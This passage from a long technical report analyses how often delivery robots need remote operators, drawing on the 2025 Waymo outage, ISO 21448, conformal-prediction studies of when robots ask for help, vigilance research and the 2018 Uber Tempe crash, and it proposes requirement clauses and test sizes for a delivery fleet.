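The trial result depends on the mix in the same way. A supplier who tests only in easy hours will report 0.5 calls per robot-hour, and one who spends half the trial in hard hours will report 3.0. Testers can avoid this by measuring the rate separately in each condition and weighting each rate by how often that condition occurs in the old town, using weather records and the market calendar. They can then spend extra time on the hard hours, which matter most to the total, without distorting the result. But weighting can't supply a rate for a condition that didn't occur during the trial, such as wet leaves if the trial ended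 in August.

### When every robot calls at once

A single snowy afternoon could produce the conditions in the last row of the table. The requirement excludes snow, so the robots should stop somewhere safe and report, but operators still have to get them home. If each robot then needs help at the hard rate, 12 robots need 330 per cent of one operator's time. An operator who can finish 20 calls an hour reaches each robot every 36 minutes. In that time the robot drives for about eight minutes, gets help for three and waits for the other 25, although the requirement allows an average wait of only four minutes.

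The average call rate doesn't show how often robots will need help at the same time. If each of the 12 robots runs into hard conditions independently for a tenth of its hours, five or more will be in trouble together only about 0.4 per cent of the time. If all 12 run into hard conditions together for a tenth of the hours, the operator is badly overloaded during those hours and 30 per cent busy the rest of the time. Both fleets average one call per robot-hour, so the staffing formula gives the same answer for both.

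On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went out. Waymo had designed its robotaxis to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a remote assistant to confirm that they could go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the robotaxis crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but a "concentrated spike" of requests created a backlog, and the waiting cars added to the traffic jams.

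SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Some cars probably stalled more than once, since only about 830 were working in the affected area during the main hours of the outage. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and people had to retrieve at least 63 cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the company. Waymo told the city that it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. One city supervisor called the support "adequate for the day-to-day", which is the level of support a company gets when it staffs for average demand.

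Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems right, because asking for confirmation is sensible for any one car. Waymo introduced the practice when its fleet was smaller and says it is now adapting it to its current scale. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that stuck cars also blocked one another. Assistants may have to free such cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. A shared cause can therefore make calls longer as well as more frequent.

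During the outage, Waymo paused the service and instructed its cars to pull over. Afterwards it changed the software. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) quotes a Waymo director saying that the company can now alert the whole fleet to a regional outage, so cars at dark traffic lights don't need to contact remote assistance.

The delivery company can't copy the software change without giving up its deliberate rule that an operator must approve every crossing where the light is out. If each of its 24 old-town robots reaches four such crossings an hour in a power cut, and each approval takes three minutes, the approvals alone need nearly five operators, but only two are on shift. Suspending deliveries seems the better plan, since power cuts are rare and a robot can wait on the pavement.

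The old-town requirement needs four more clauses to cover all this:

1. Robots shall call no more than 0.5 times per robot-hour in easy conditions and 5.5 times in hard ones. Conditions are hard when the market is open or rain is heavy.
2. The limit of four minutes on the average wait shall hold in every single hour of operation within the stated conditions, and not only over the month.
3. In a power cut, sudden snow, a network failure or a faulty software update, all 24 robots shall be able to wait safely for two hours, and one command shall be enough to suspend the whole fleet.
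4. If hard conditions take up more than 10 per cent of a month's hours, the company shall add operators or run fewer robots.

The first clause makes the supplier responsible for how the robots perform in each condition, and the fourth makes the company responsible for how often each condition occurs. With a single overall rate, the two would argue about whether the robots or the weather had caused any excess interventions.

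### Conditions nobody foresaw

The weighted average works only for conditions on the list. Leahy and colleagues call conditions not on the list "unknown unknowns" and count them among the main obstacles to verifying autonomous systems. Engineers check requirements against a model of the environment, and they can't model conditions they don't know about. Unknown conditions arise when people use a system somewhere its designers didn't intend, when the place changes, and when the system changes the place. It is easy to overlook the system's own effect. For example, once robots pass every few minutes, children may discover that standing in front of one makes it stop.

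The company can still estimate how often surprises will occur. A method that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates the chance that the next call has a new cause by dividing the number of causes that have appeared exactly once by the total number of calls. If 20 of the first 1,000 calls had causes that appeared only once, about 2 per cent of future calls will be surprises, or about five a day at 240 calls a day. The estimate assumes that problems on the streets will keep arising as they did before. It also misses any surprise that the robots fail to call about.

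### The operational design domain

Nobody can promise a call rate for every possible condition, so engineers limit the promise to the conditions in the system's operational design domain. Under ISO 21448, these conditions can be spatial, temporal, environmental or intrinsic to the system, such as its speed or computing capability (ISO, 2022). The old-town requirement already limits the place, hours and weather, and the company could also set a top speed and require a clean camera.

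A robot has to detect when it leaves the domain. A map and a clock are enough to check place and time, but weather is harder. *Adaptive Autonomy in Human-on-the-Loop Vision-Based Robotics Systems* (Abraham, Carmichael and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method for rescue drones. The team trained software to label video with the weather and the light. The drone would compare those labels with the labels on the images used to train its vision system. If the video shows a lot of snow and the training images contained almost none, the drone should rely less on its vision and ask a person to confirm what it has found. The comparison is useful because vision software can report high confidence even when it is wrong in unfamiliar conditions. The paper presents a design and leaves full implementation to future work.

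The comparison also works only for features somebody chose to label. Leahy and colleagues want methods that can tell whether a system has left its operating envelope or its model describes the envelope wrongly. For example, a delivery robot might infer ice from the air temperature. On a clear evening, the pavement can freeze while the air is still above freezing, so the robot would be outside its domain while its software classified it as inside.

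A monitor can detect that a robot has left its domain because its brakes have weakened, but engineers must decide beforehand whether the robot should then brake earlier, avoid slopes or stop. The requirement therefore has to state the fallback for each way of leaving the domain. It should also require a count of exits, because a robot that stops whenever it drizzles may rarely call for help but also make few deliveries.

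### Known and unknown hazards in ISO 21448

ISO 21448 covers road vehicles that behave dangerously although nothing has broken, because a sensor or algorithm couldn't handle the situation or because nobody specified what the vehicle should do. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers parts that fail. The feature of the situation that sets off the dangerous behaviour is called a triggering condition. In one example from ISO 21448, an emergency braking system misidentifies a road sign as a vehicle ahead and brakes on a motorway. ISO 21448 also covers any remote assistance that could create a hazard.

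The standard sorts scenarios into four areas according to whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them.

| Area | Scenario | Example from the old town | What a robot is likely to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known and not hazardous | A skip on a wide pavement | Drives round it, or calls if stuck |
| 2 | Known and hazardous | A pedestrian light that is out | Waits at the kerb and calls |
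| 3 | Unknown and hazardous | A new mirrored shop front that looks like open pavement | Drives on without calling |
| 4 | Unknown and not hazardous | A brass band | Copes, or calls needlessly |

Developers try to shrink areas 2 and 3. They test the known hazards directly and look for unknown ones with long drives, simulations and reports from vehicles already in use. Once they find the mirrored shop front, it moves from area 3 to area 2. Until they have a better fix, the robots will probably stop there and call for help, which makes the fleet safer but raises its call rate.

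A ceiling on calls therefore gives a supplier close to the limit a reason not to look for new hazards. One remedy is to exclude calls about a newly reported hazard from the count for the first 30 days. This gives the supplier time to fix the problem and removes the reason to hide it.

### Asking when unsure

Robots may also be able to ask for help in situations that nobody listed in advance, if their software can estimate its own uncertainty. In the simplest design, the robot asks for help whenever its uncertainty exceeds a threshold. A low threshold causes needless requests, while a high one causes silent errors, where the robot makes a mistake without asking for help.

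Abraham and colleagues recount that, in the 2018 Uber crash, the car's software detected the pedestrian six seconds before impact and classified her as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle. It identified the need for emergency braking only 1.3 seconds before impact, and Uber hadn't designed it to alert the safety driver. Repeated changes in classification are a usable sign of uncertainty, although six seconds leaves a person little time to respond.

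Abraham and colleagues propose three bands for their drones instead of one threshold: no intervention, possible intervention and required intervention. They add hysteresis, so a request starts at a higher level than it ends, which prevents a flicker in the image from producing a string of requests. Engineers would adjust the bands to suit the number of people available. If several drones request help at once, the operator takes the most important request and the other drones act on their best estimate until the operator can review it. That may suit a drone deciding whether to follow a possible victim, but a delivery robot at a traffic light that is out should keep waiting.

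In *Learning When to Ask for Help*, Igbinedion (2023) measured the trade-off between success and asking for help in simulated buildings. A robot had to reach a given point, and a second program learned when to hand control to a helper, a route planner that always had the shortest path. Training rewarded success and penalised asking.

| Penalty for asking | Share of moves made by the helper | Trips completed |
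|---|---|---|
| No helper available | 0% | 52.3% |
| High | 12.6% | 62.2% |
| Medium | 30.0% | 90.6% |
| None | 71.4% | 95.9% |

The rate of help varied almost sixfold with one setting, even though the robot and the buildings stayed the same. Igbinedion then moved the system to a simulation of an unfamiliar university building, with a real person as the helper. The robot completed at most 9 per cent of trips alone and 93 per cent with help, and the person made 23 per cent of the moves. So the robot got less help in a building where it could rarely finish a trip alone than it had with the medium penalty in the earlier buildings. The test was small and the helper was different, but the result suggests that a low rate of requests is poor evidence of an easy environment or a capable robot.

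### A guarantee, with conditions

Choosing a threshold by trial and error gives no guarantee about the remaining errors. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) set the threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that provides such a guarantee. Their robot used a language model to plan. When it was told to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there were two bowls on the counter, it had to decide whether to choose one or ask.

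The method works in four steps:

1. The language model lists several possible actions, plus "an option not listed here", and gives each a confidence score between 0 and 1.
2. Beforehand, people label the correct action in a set of calibration cases. Each case gets an error score of 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct action.
3. The engineers choose a target, such as 90 per cent, and find the error score that about 90 per cent of the calibration cases don't exceed.
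4. In a new case, the robot keeps every action whose own error score is no higher than that. If one action is left, the robot carries it out. If several are left, it asks a person to choose.

Suppose there are 99 calibration cases and the 90th smallest error score is 0.8. The robot then keeps every action with a confidence of at least 0.2. If the model assigns 0.55 to the plastic bowl and 0.35 to the metal bowl, the robot keeps both and asks for help. If the model assigns them 0.85 and 0.10, the robot keeps only the plastic bowl and acts.

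The guarantee comes from ranking the error scores. If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places. It therefore has at least a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the correct action is on the robot's list. This holds even if the model's confidence scores are poor, but poor scores leave more actions on the list, so the robot asks for help more often.

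The guarantee therefore covers the success rate and does not limit how often the robot asks for help. A robot arm sorting toy food had a target success rate of 75 per cent. It succeeded in 74 per cent of 50 trials, but asked for help at 58 per cent of steps and in 92 per cent of trials. In an office kitchen, a mobile robot with a target of 85 per cent chose a correct plan 87 per cent of the time and asked for help in 67 per cent of cases. Ren and colleagues also tested a weaker language model without running the robot. It still chose a correct plan 87 per cent of the time, but asked for help in 86 per cent of cases. A buyer can fix either the success rate or the rate of requests, but the other then depends on the environment and the quality of the model.

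The guarantee also depends on assumptions that will be harder to meet on a city street. It covers the choice of plan but not its execution, and the kitchen robot finished only 76 per cent of its tasks. It also assumes that the person always answers correctly. If an operator got one answer in 20 wrong, the kitchen result would fall by roughly three percentage points.

Above all, new cases have to resemble the calibration cases. Statisticians call this exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the old and new cases together would not change their statistics. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the guarantee is also "marginal", so it holds on average over all cases. A delivery robot that was right 95 per cent of the time in easy conditions and 45 per cent in hard ones would still meet a 90 per cent target, given the old town's mix of conditions. If hard conditions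 rose to 30 per cent of the hours, the robot's overall accuracy would fall to 80 per cent. To get a guarantee for market days, the company would have to calibrate for them separately.

### What later methods add

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a warning system designed to miss 5 per cent of failures. The researchers varied how often the robot started in each half of a room, which changed the mix of failures. The miss rate stayed near 5 per cent when the original data included both kinds of failure, even in different proportions. When the data left out one kind, the miss rate rose sharply as that kind became more common. A trial therefore needs to include some wet market days, though not exactly the right number.

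Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026), in *ENCP*, studied programs that follow spoken-style directions through simulated buildings. Earlier uses of conformal prediction often treated each step separately, but a wrong turn affects every later step. On one set of routes, with a target of 90 per cent, the step-by-step method kept the correct move on its list of possible moves at only 85 to 89 per cent of steps. Feliren and colleagues instead scored each route by its worst step, much as Ren and colleagues had done for plans of fixed length. This raised the figure to between 94 and 99 per cent but made the lists longer, with one program's average rising from 2.6 moves to 6.7.

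A stricter test is whether the list contains the correct move at every step of a route. The new method met that target when the test routes came from the same pool as the calibration routes. In buildings new to the programs, it fell short in five of the six combinations of program and task tested. A company that calibrates its robots in one district and sends them to another should expect a similar shortfall.

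Feliren and colleagues also let one program ask for help whenever its list grew too long. Without help, it completed 71.2 per cent of routes. This rose to 76.9 per cent at an ask rate of 6.4 per cent, 91.1 per cent at 32.3 per cent, and 98.8 per cent at 68.7 per cent. Each extra percentage point of asking added about 0.9 points of success at first, but only 0.2 between the two highest rates. Real operators would probably do worse, because the simulated helper knew the whole building and never made a mistake. Feliren and colleagues also compared the thresholds for asking on the test buildings, so the figures don't show how a threshold chosen in advance would perform.

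Other researchers doubt that conformal prediction suits every robot. *INSIGHT* (2025) examines models that turn camera images and instructions directly into movements. It finds that a program trained on detailed examples of when help was needed requested help most reliably, and treats conformal prediction as a useful baseline. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) contrasts conformal prediction's coverage guarantee with methods that assign a penalty to each question.

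The delivery company could easily use prices to decide when a robot should call for help. At £24 an hour, a three-minute call costs £1.20. If a failed delivery costs £12, a robot should call when help would avert a failure that is otherwise more than 10 per cent likely. When other robots are queueing, each call also delays them, so the robot should ask less often about late deliveries. It should still ask about a dead light, however long the queue, because an error there could kill someone.

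A request is also wasted if the person can't help. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained a program to predict both how far a robot would get alone and how much a person would improve on that. Twenty people then each supervised a four-legged robot exploring an outdoor site in three ten-minute sessions. In one session the robot sent no alerts. In another it sent alerts under fixed rules, for example when it had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds. In the third, the trained program determined when to send alerts.

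| | No alerts | Fixed rules | Trained program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts per session | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Area explored (square metres) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts that led to useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The trained program cut alerts by 37 per cent while the robot explored 14 per cent more ground, so fewer requests need not mean more silent errors. The program learned entirely from simulated missions, which is encouraging for its use in new places. But the study involved one robot at one site and mostly novice operators, and Jiang and colleagues leave several robots competing for one operator to future work. Even the reduced rate was 64 alerts an hour, which an operator in the old town would need more than three hours to handle.

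### Narrow the environment or improve the robot

ISO 21448 lists three kinds of measure that directly affect a call rate: modifying the system, restricting what it does, and handing authority to a person. Handing more decisions to people increases the number of calls, so a supplier that has exceeded its limit has to modify the robots or restrict what they do.

In the old town after the extra market days, 30 per cent of hours are hard and the robots make two calls per robot-hour. The supplier could get back to the overall ceiling of one call by improving the robots until they called 2.2 times an hour in hard conditions instead of 5.5. It could reach the same rate without improving the robots by withdrawing them from about three-quarters of the hard hours. That would bring the hard share back to 10 per cent but cut the service by 22 per cent, or about 107 of the fleet's 480 daily deliveries.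 The supplier could also reduce calls by raising the robots' uncertainty threshold and accepting more silent errors.

*System Design in the Era of IoT* (Sifakis, 2018) describes the degree of autonomy as the product of three independent factors: the complexity of the environment, the complexity of the mission, and the absence of human intervention. This helps distinguish improving a system from restricting where it operates. If a supplier reduces calls by choosing easier streets, human intervention falls but so does the complexity of the environment, so the product may not change. Sifakis notes that Level 4 driving already works by restricting the environment. The factors are less independent than the formula implies, though, since the old-town robots call 11 times as often in hard conditions as in easy ones.

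Restriction can be the honest choice, and it is usually quicker than improvement. Enough restriction removes the need for autonomy. Leahy and colleagues class a robot in an assembly plant as automated rather than autonomous, because its surroundings are so strictly controlled that engineers can predict everything it will do. For the old town, restriction makes sense for snow and power cuts, which are rare, affect every robot at once and give engineers few chances to test a fix. Improvement makes more sense for the market, where engineers can learn from dozens of calls every week and where many of the customers probably are.

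The company should make that choice itself instead of leaving it to whoever is trying to meet the ceiling. It could require the robots to work at least 95 per cent of their scheduled hours each month, and at least 90 per cent of the hours when the market is open. Only hours lost to snow, ice or power cuts would be exempt.

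## Whether operators can do their part when interventions are rare

In the delivery company's first district, operators steer robots 16 times a day, or eight times each. If better software removed 99 per cent of these takeovers, each operator would steer a robot about once every 12 working days. The remaining cases would be the ones the software couldn't handle, and the operators would face them with little recent practice.

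*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much as they can. The operators keep the tasks that nobody has worked out how to automate, and they also have to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Automation therefore removes the easy parts of the work, which used to give operators practice for the hard parts.

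When interventions are rare, takeovers go badly for several reasons. Physical skills fade without use. An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, but after months of only watching may overshoot back and forth like a novice. People also struggle to recall knowledge they seldom use. Finally, someone who hasn't been controlling the process doesn't know what state it is in. An operator who suddenly has to rescue a delivery robot gets a few seconds to find out. By comparison, Bainbridge notes that operators who run plants by hand may arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the plant is doing.

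Bainbridge cites vigilance research from 1950 which found that even highly motivated people can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

*Ironies of Automation* is a short argument based on other people's studies, and it gives no figures for how much worse operators get. Later experiments measured two parts of the problem: how quickly people take over and how often they miss rare events.

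### How quickly people take over

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants in total. Take-over time was measured from the alert, or the appearance of the hazard, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. It averaged 2.72 seconds, but the means for different groups and conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds.

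| Condition | Effect on the mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Taking over for the second time, not the first | 1.0 s faster |
| Being able to anticipate the request | 0.5 s faster |
| Alert with sound, not only a visual signal | 1.4 s faster |
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.3 s slower |
| Having had eyes closed | 1.2 s slower |
| Having more time available | 1.4 s slower |

The first row matters most for rare interventions, because someone who takes over once in several months is more or less a beginner each time. But 92 of the 129 experiments tested the same people under more than one condition, so many of the takeover times come from drivers who had just practised.

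The average also understates response times because the experiments left out participants who never reacted. Zhang and colleagues point out that crashes depend on the slowest responses, such as those of a driver who has fallen asleep, and that they can't tell from their data how much time is safe. Nearly all the experiments used simulators, where a slow response can't injure anyone.

### How often people miss rare events

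In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people searching pictures for a target missed 7 per cent of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

Experts at work also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. Cancer remained rare, at about 1 per cent of cases, and the radiologists missed 30 per cent of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 X-rays in one sitting, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12 per cent. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal work. The radiologists also knew that the second reading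 was an experiment, so the frequency of cancer was not the only difference. But people would presumably try harder with what they believe are real patients, so lack of effort is unlikely to explain the higher miss rate in normal work.

People miss even rarer targets much more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. In the study it describes, *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), detection rose with the logarithm of frequency, so each halving of the frequency lowered detection by roughly the same number of percentage points. The data therefore show no frequency above which people can be relied on.

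Dangerous mistakes by the old-town robots would be rarer still. Each operator has about two minutes an hour to watch each of 12 robots. If a glance lasts ten seconds, the operator can make 144 glances an hour across all 12. At one undetected dangerous mistake per 1,000 robot-hours, the operator makes 12,000 glances for every mistake, and most mistakes happen when the operator isn't looking at that robot.

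The earlier comparison of hazards assumed that an operator constantly watching one robot catches nine in ten dangerous mistakes, which now looks too high. If the operator caught seven in ten, as the radiologists did, one mistake would get through every 3,300 robot-hours instead of every 10,000.

People miss rare targets partly because their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 per cent of trials, and attributed most misses of the rarer ones to wandering attention.

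It is less certain how well these results transfer to a control room. In *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes and target events*, Paavola and Moore (2025) note that standard experiments use still pictures in separate trials of about two seconds, whereas a lifeguard, for example, watches a moving scene continuously. Other researchers have found the effect in moving displays and with road hazards, so it probably applies to robot video too, but the percentages could be quite different.

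### Several robots, or an AI agent

Experiments with several robots are usually too short to test rare interventions. In Cummings and Mitchell's drone study and Jiang and colleagues' study of a four-legged robot, no session ran past Bainbridge's half-hour limit, and something needed attention every few minutes. Neither study can show how well someone responds after waiting three weeks for a call.

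Besides practice in steering a robot, operators need practice in judging when to leave it alone, as the experts in the 2026 simulator study often did. A few hours in a simulator can't show how fast that judgement fades, or how attentive people are after a year without problems.

People who supervise AI agents can also miss rare errors, even if they intervene all the time. In Hsu and colleagues' banking example, an analyst has to approve the outcome of every money-laundering alert the agent reviews. If the agent is wrong once in 100 alerts, the analyst intervenes 100 times for each error. The search experiments suggest that the analyst will miss a larger share of errors than if the agent were wrong half the time, although reading a case file differs from searching a picture. Frequent intervention therefore doesn't keep people alert if they almost never need to disagree. A bank could measure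 the problem as Evans and colleagues did, by slipping cases with known errors into the normal workload.

### The crash in Tempe

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had a person at the wheel whose main job was to intervene. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was travelling at about 45 miles an hour at night on a lit road.

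| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a bend, and an attentive driver could now be expected to see her |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle and predicts that she will stay where she is |
| 1.2 | The software determines that a collision is imminent and holds off braking for one second |
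| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds and the software starts to slow the car gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer |

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it. Earlier in the trip, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and called such long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency".

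It also blamed Uber. The company had designed the one-second delay to prevent needless braking for false alarms and relied on the operator to act during that second, but the car didn't alert her when the delay began. If full automatic braking could no longer prevent a crash, the software would not brake hard just to reduce its severity. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking and cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It recorded the operators on video but rarely checked the recordings.

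The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Avoiding it may have been harder than this suggests, because the operator had to be braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend to stop in time. In the experiments that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, drivers who were supposed to be monitoring the road took 2.1 seconds on average just to begin responding. Uber's rule that operators keep a foot above the brake should have saved some time, but a person who first noticed the pedestrian after the bend would have had almost no margin.

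*Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications* (2023) traces the death to two missing requirements: that the car alert the operator when its software was struggling to identify an object, and that it detect when she was distracted. Both would have been easy to write. The requirement that "the operator shall intervene in an emergency" assigned the decision clearly enough, but nobody had checked that a person could carry it out.

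### Comparing the time needed with the time available

Engineers could make that check before they rely on an operator. Sherry and Bashatah's *The Need to Update Design and Certification Performance Standards for Operator Intervention* starts with how American regulators test airliners. Test pilots wait before responding to an autopilot fault, allowing one second to detect it and three to react. The three-second figure dates from a 1968 circular, written when crews watched the autopilot constantly. Test pilots also know which fault is coming, while pilots on ordinary flights don't expect one.

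Sherry and Bashatah would replace the fixed allowance with a calculation for each hazard:

1. Estimate the range of times between the first sign of trouble and the harm.
2. Split the operator's procedure into steps and give each step a range of durations. Steps take longer if they are rare, or if the cue for them is missing, out of view, lost in clutter or ambiguous.
3. Simulate the whole procedure many times, drawing a duration for each step.
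4. Count how often the procedure takes longer than the time available. Accept the design only if this happens in fewer than 0.1 per cent of runs.

Suppose a separate sensor in the old town sounds an alarm when a robot is heading for a road 30 metres away. At top speed, the robot must start braking within about 17 seconds. The company might estimate these times for an operator with 12 robots:

| Step | Usual time | Slow time | Chance of being slow |
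|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the alarm | 2 s | 7 s | 5% |
| Find the robot on the screen | 3 s | 7 s | 5% |
| Understand the picture | 4 s | 10 s | 10% |
| Press stop | 1 s | 1 s | – |
| Delays on the link | 0.6 s | 0.6 s | – |

The average response takes just under 12 seconds. The operator has 17 seconds, which is enough if one step is slow but not if two are. If the steps are slow independently of one another, two or more are slow in 1.2 per cent of cases, which is 12 times the limit. Sounding the alarm at 40 metres gives the operator six more seconds. The procedure then fails only when all three steps are slow, which happens in 0.025 per cent of cases and is within the limit.

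That result might not hold in two situations. A drowsy operator may be slow at everything, and if the slow steps always came together, the procedure would fail in 5 per cent of cases even with the earlier alarm. Operators are also on calls for 60 per cent of the shift. If they finish their calls before responding, the procedure will fail more than half the time, so the alarm has to interrupt the call.

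Simulation is necessary because trials would take too long. With two operators each doing one trial a day, the 2,995 consecutive successes needed to show a failure rate below one in 1,000 would take about four years. But the simulation depends on the step times, which the company would have to measure with operators who aren't expecting an alarm. The simulation must also include the chance that an operator never responds. Sherry and Bashatah studied 48 crashes of vehicles with automated features and had to exclude 13 for lack of usable data, in some cases because the driver never intervened.

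The method also identifies hazards that no operator can prevent. In seven of the ten rear-end crashes with usable data, the car would have needed to brake harder than 0.7 g, so Sherry and Bashatah classify intervention as impossible. In the other three, the driver responded but did not brake hard enough.

### Which remedies work

**An automatic fallback that needs no operator** has the best support. After the Tempe crash, a British laboratory, Thatcham Research, repeated the situation with a dummy and a standard Volvo of the same model. With its emergency braking on, the car either missed the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown wherever shutting down is simple and cheap. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge considers a reliable automatic response necessary whatever it costs, and would not build the plant if such a response were impossible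 and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. Stopping a delivery robot usually costs little, so the company has no good reason to make an operator the only protection at a kerb. However, the fallback works only if something detects the hazard. A robot that mistakes a flooded underpass for wet pavement won't stop unless it has, for example, a separate water sensor.

Earlier and more noticeable warnings also help. Zhang and colleagues found that adding sound or vibration to a visual alert saved drivers about 1.4 seconds, though only a few experiments made that comparison. They advise engineers to give drivers more time rather than invent new kinds of alert. The robot example supports this advice, since ten more metres of warning cut failures by a factor of almost 50. But earlier warnings also cause more false alarms, because sensor detections are less certain at 40 metres than at 30.

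Drills have mixed results. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter that appeared in 10 per cent of displays. They missed it less often in 250 ordinary displays when 50 extra displays containing the letter were mixed in, with feedback after each. The benefit seems to have come from making the letter feel more common, not from the feedback.

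When students searched for two letters and all the extra displays contained the same one, they got no better at finding the other. Drills with flooded underpasses may therefore do nothing to help an operator notice a robot swerving towards a kerb. Drills also cannot cover hazards that nobody has thought of, which is why Bainbridge wanted training to teach general strategies.

Earlier researchers had less success. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a test of seven remedies for missed rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. False alarms matter less for the robots, which can be moving again within 30 seconds after an operator releases them, than for a patient wrongly told she may have cancer. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserted test cases were no better than having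 two people check each X-ray. But a second person costs another salary, and Becker and colleagues report conflicting experimental results on whether a second searcher reduces the problem.

**Active tasks** have the least direct evidence. Bainbridge suggests that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. This should preserve their steering skills but may not make them better at watching. Uber gave its operators the active task of recording unusual events on a tablet, but the operator in Tempe still watched television. A more promising idea is for the two operators in the first district to swap roles every half hour, with one taking calls while the other watches the screens. That stays within the limit on vigilance, but the company would have to try it to find out whether it works.

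### A minimum amount of practice

The findings support regular practice to keep operators' skill and attention from fading, but they don't support requiring a minimum number of interventions if that means making robots call for help when they don't need it. Bainbridge warns that operators stop trusting a system if somebody artificially raises its failure rate. Extra calls would also draw operators' attention away from the other robots.

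The experiments don't supply a number either. None of them compares operators who intervene every day with operators who intervene every month, and detection falls steadily as targets become rarer. For one glance in 100 to show a hazard, at 144 glances an hour, the company would have to stage about 14 hazards in a ten-hour shift. People in the laboratory still missed 30 per cent of targets at that frequency.

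It makes more sense to set the minimum by results. Airports in many countries already project false images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and tell the screener afterwards that the image was a test. Becker and colleagues report that screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard have to retrain. The delivery company could write a similar clause:

*Each operator shall steer a robot by hand for at least ten minutes in every shift. The company shall show each operator at least 14 staged hazards a shift, of at least five kinds and at unannounced times, and shall say after each one that it was a test. An operator who misses more than one in ten over a month shall retrain before supervising robots alone. If the operators together miss more than one in ten, the company shall stage more hazards or give each operator fewer robots.*

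The ten minutes and the five kinds are starting guesses. Over 20 shifts, each operator would see 280 staged hazards, enough to distinguish fairly reliably between an operator who misses 10 per cent and one who misses 20 per cent. Staged hazards would not count towards the ceiling on calls, so the supplier could keep reducing real calls.

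## Whether intervention counts show that the requirement is met

Suppose the company adds a safety clause to the old-town requirement: operators shall make no more than one safety-critical intervention per 1,000 robot-hours, and the test shall establish this with 95 per cent confidence. An intervention is safety-critical if the robot would probably have hurt somebody without it. The fleet runs for 240 robot-hours a day, and after two weeks the log contains no safety-critical interventions. Does this show that the fleet meets the requirement?

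### How many hours a test needs

If events arrive independently and at a constant rate, the number of events in a test follows a Poisson distribution. A fleet exactly at the limit of one event per 1,000 robot-hours averages m = T/1,000 events in T robot-hours, and its chance of having none is e^(−m). That chance falls to 5 per cent when m is 2.996, so about 3,000 robot-hours without an event are enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that a fleet meets the limit. If testers allow one event, m must rise to 4.744, where the chance of having none or one, e^(−m) × (1 + m), is 5 per cent. Allowing two events raises m to 6.296.

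| Events allowed | Robot-hours needed | Days in the old town | Chance of passing if the true rate is half the limit | Chance of passing if it is a tenth of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,996 | 12.5 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,744 | 20 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6,296 | 26 | 39% | 97% |

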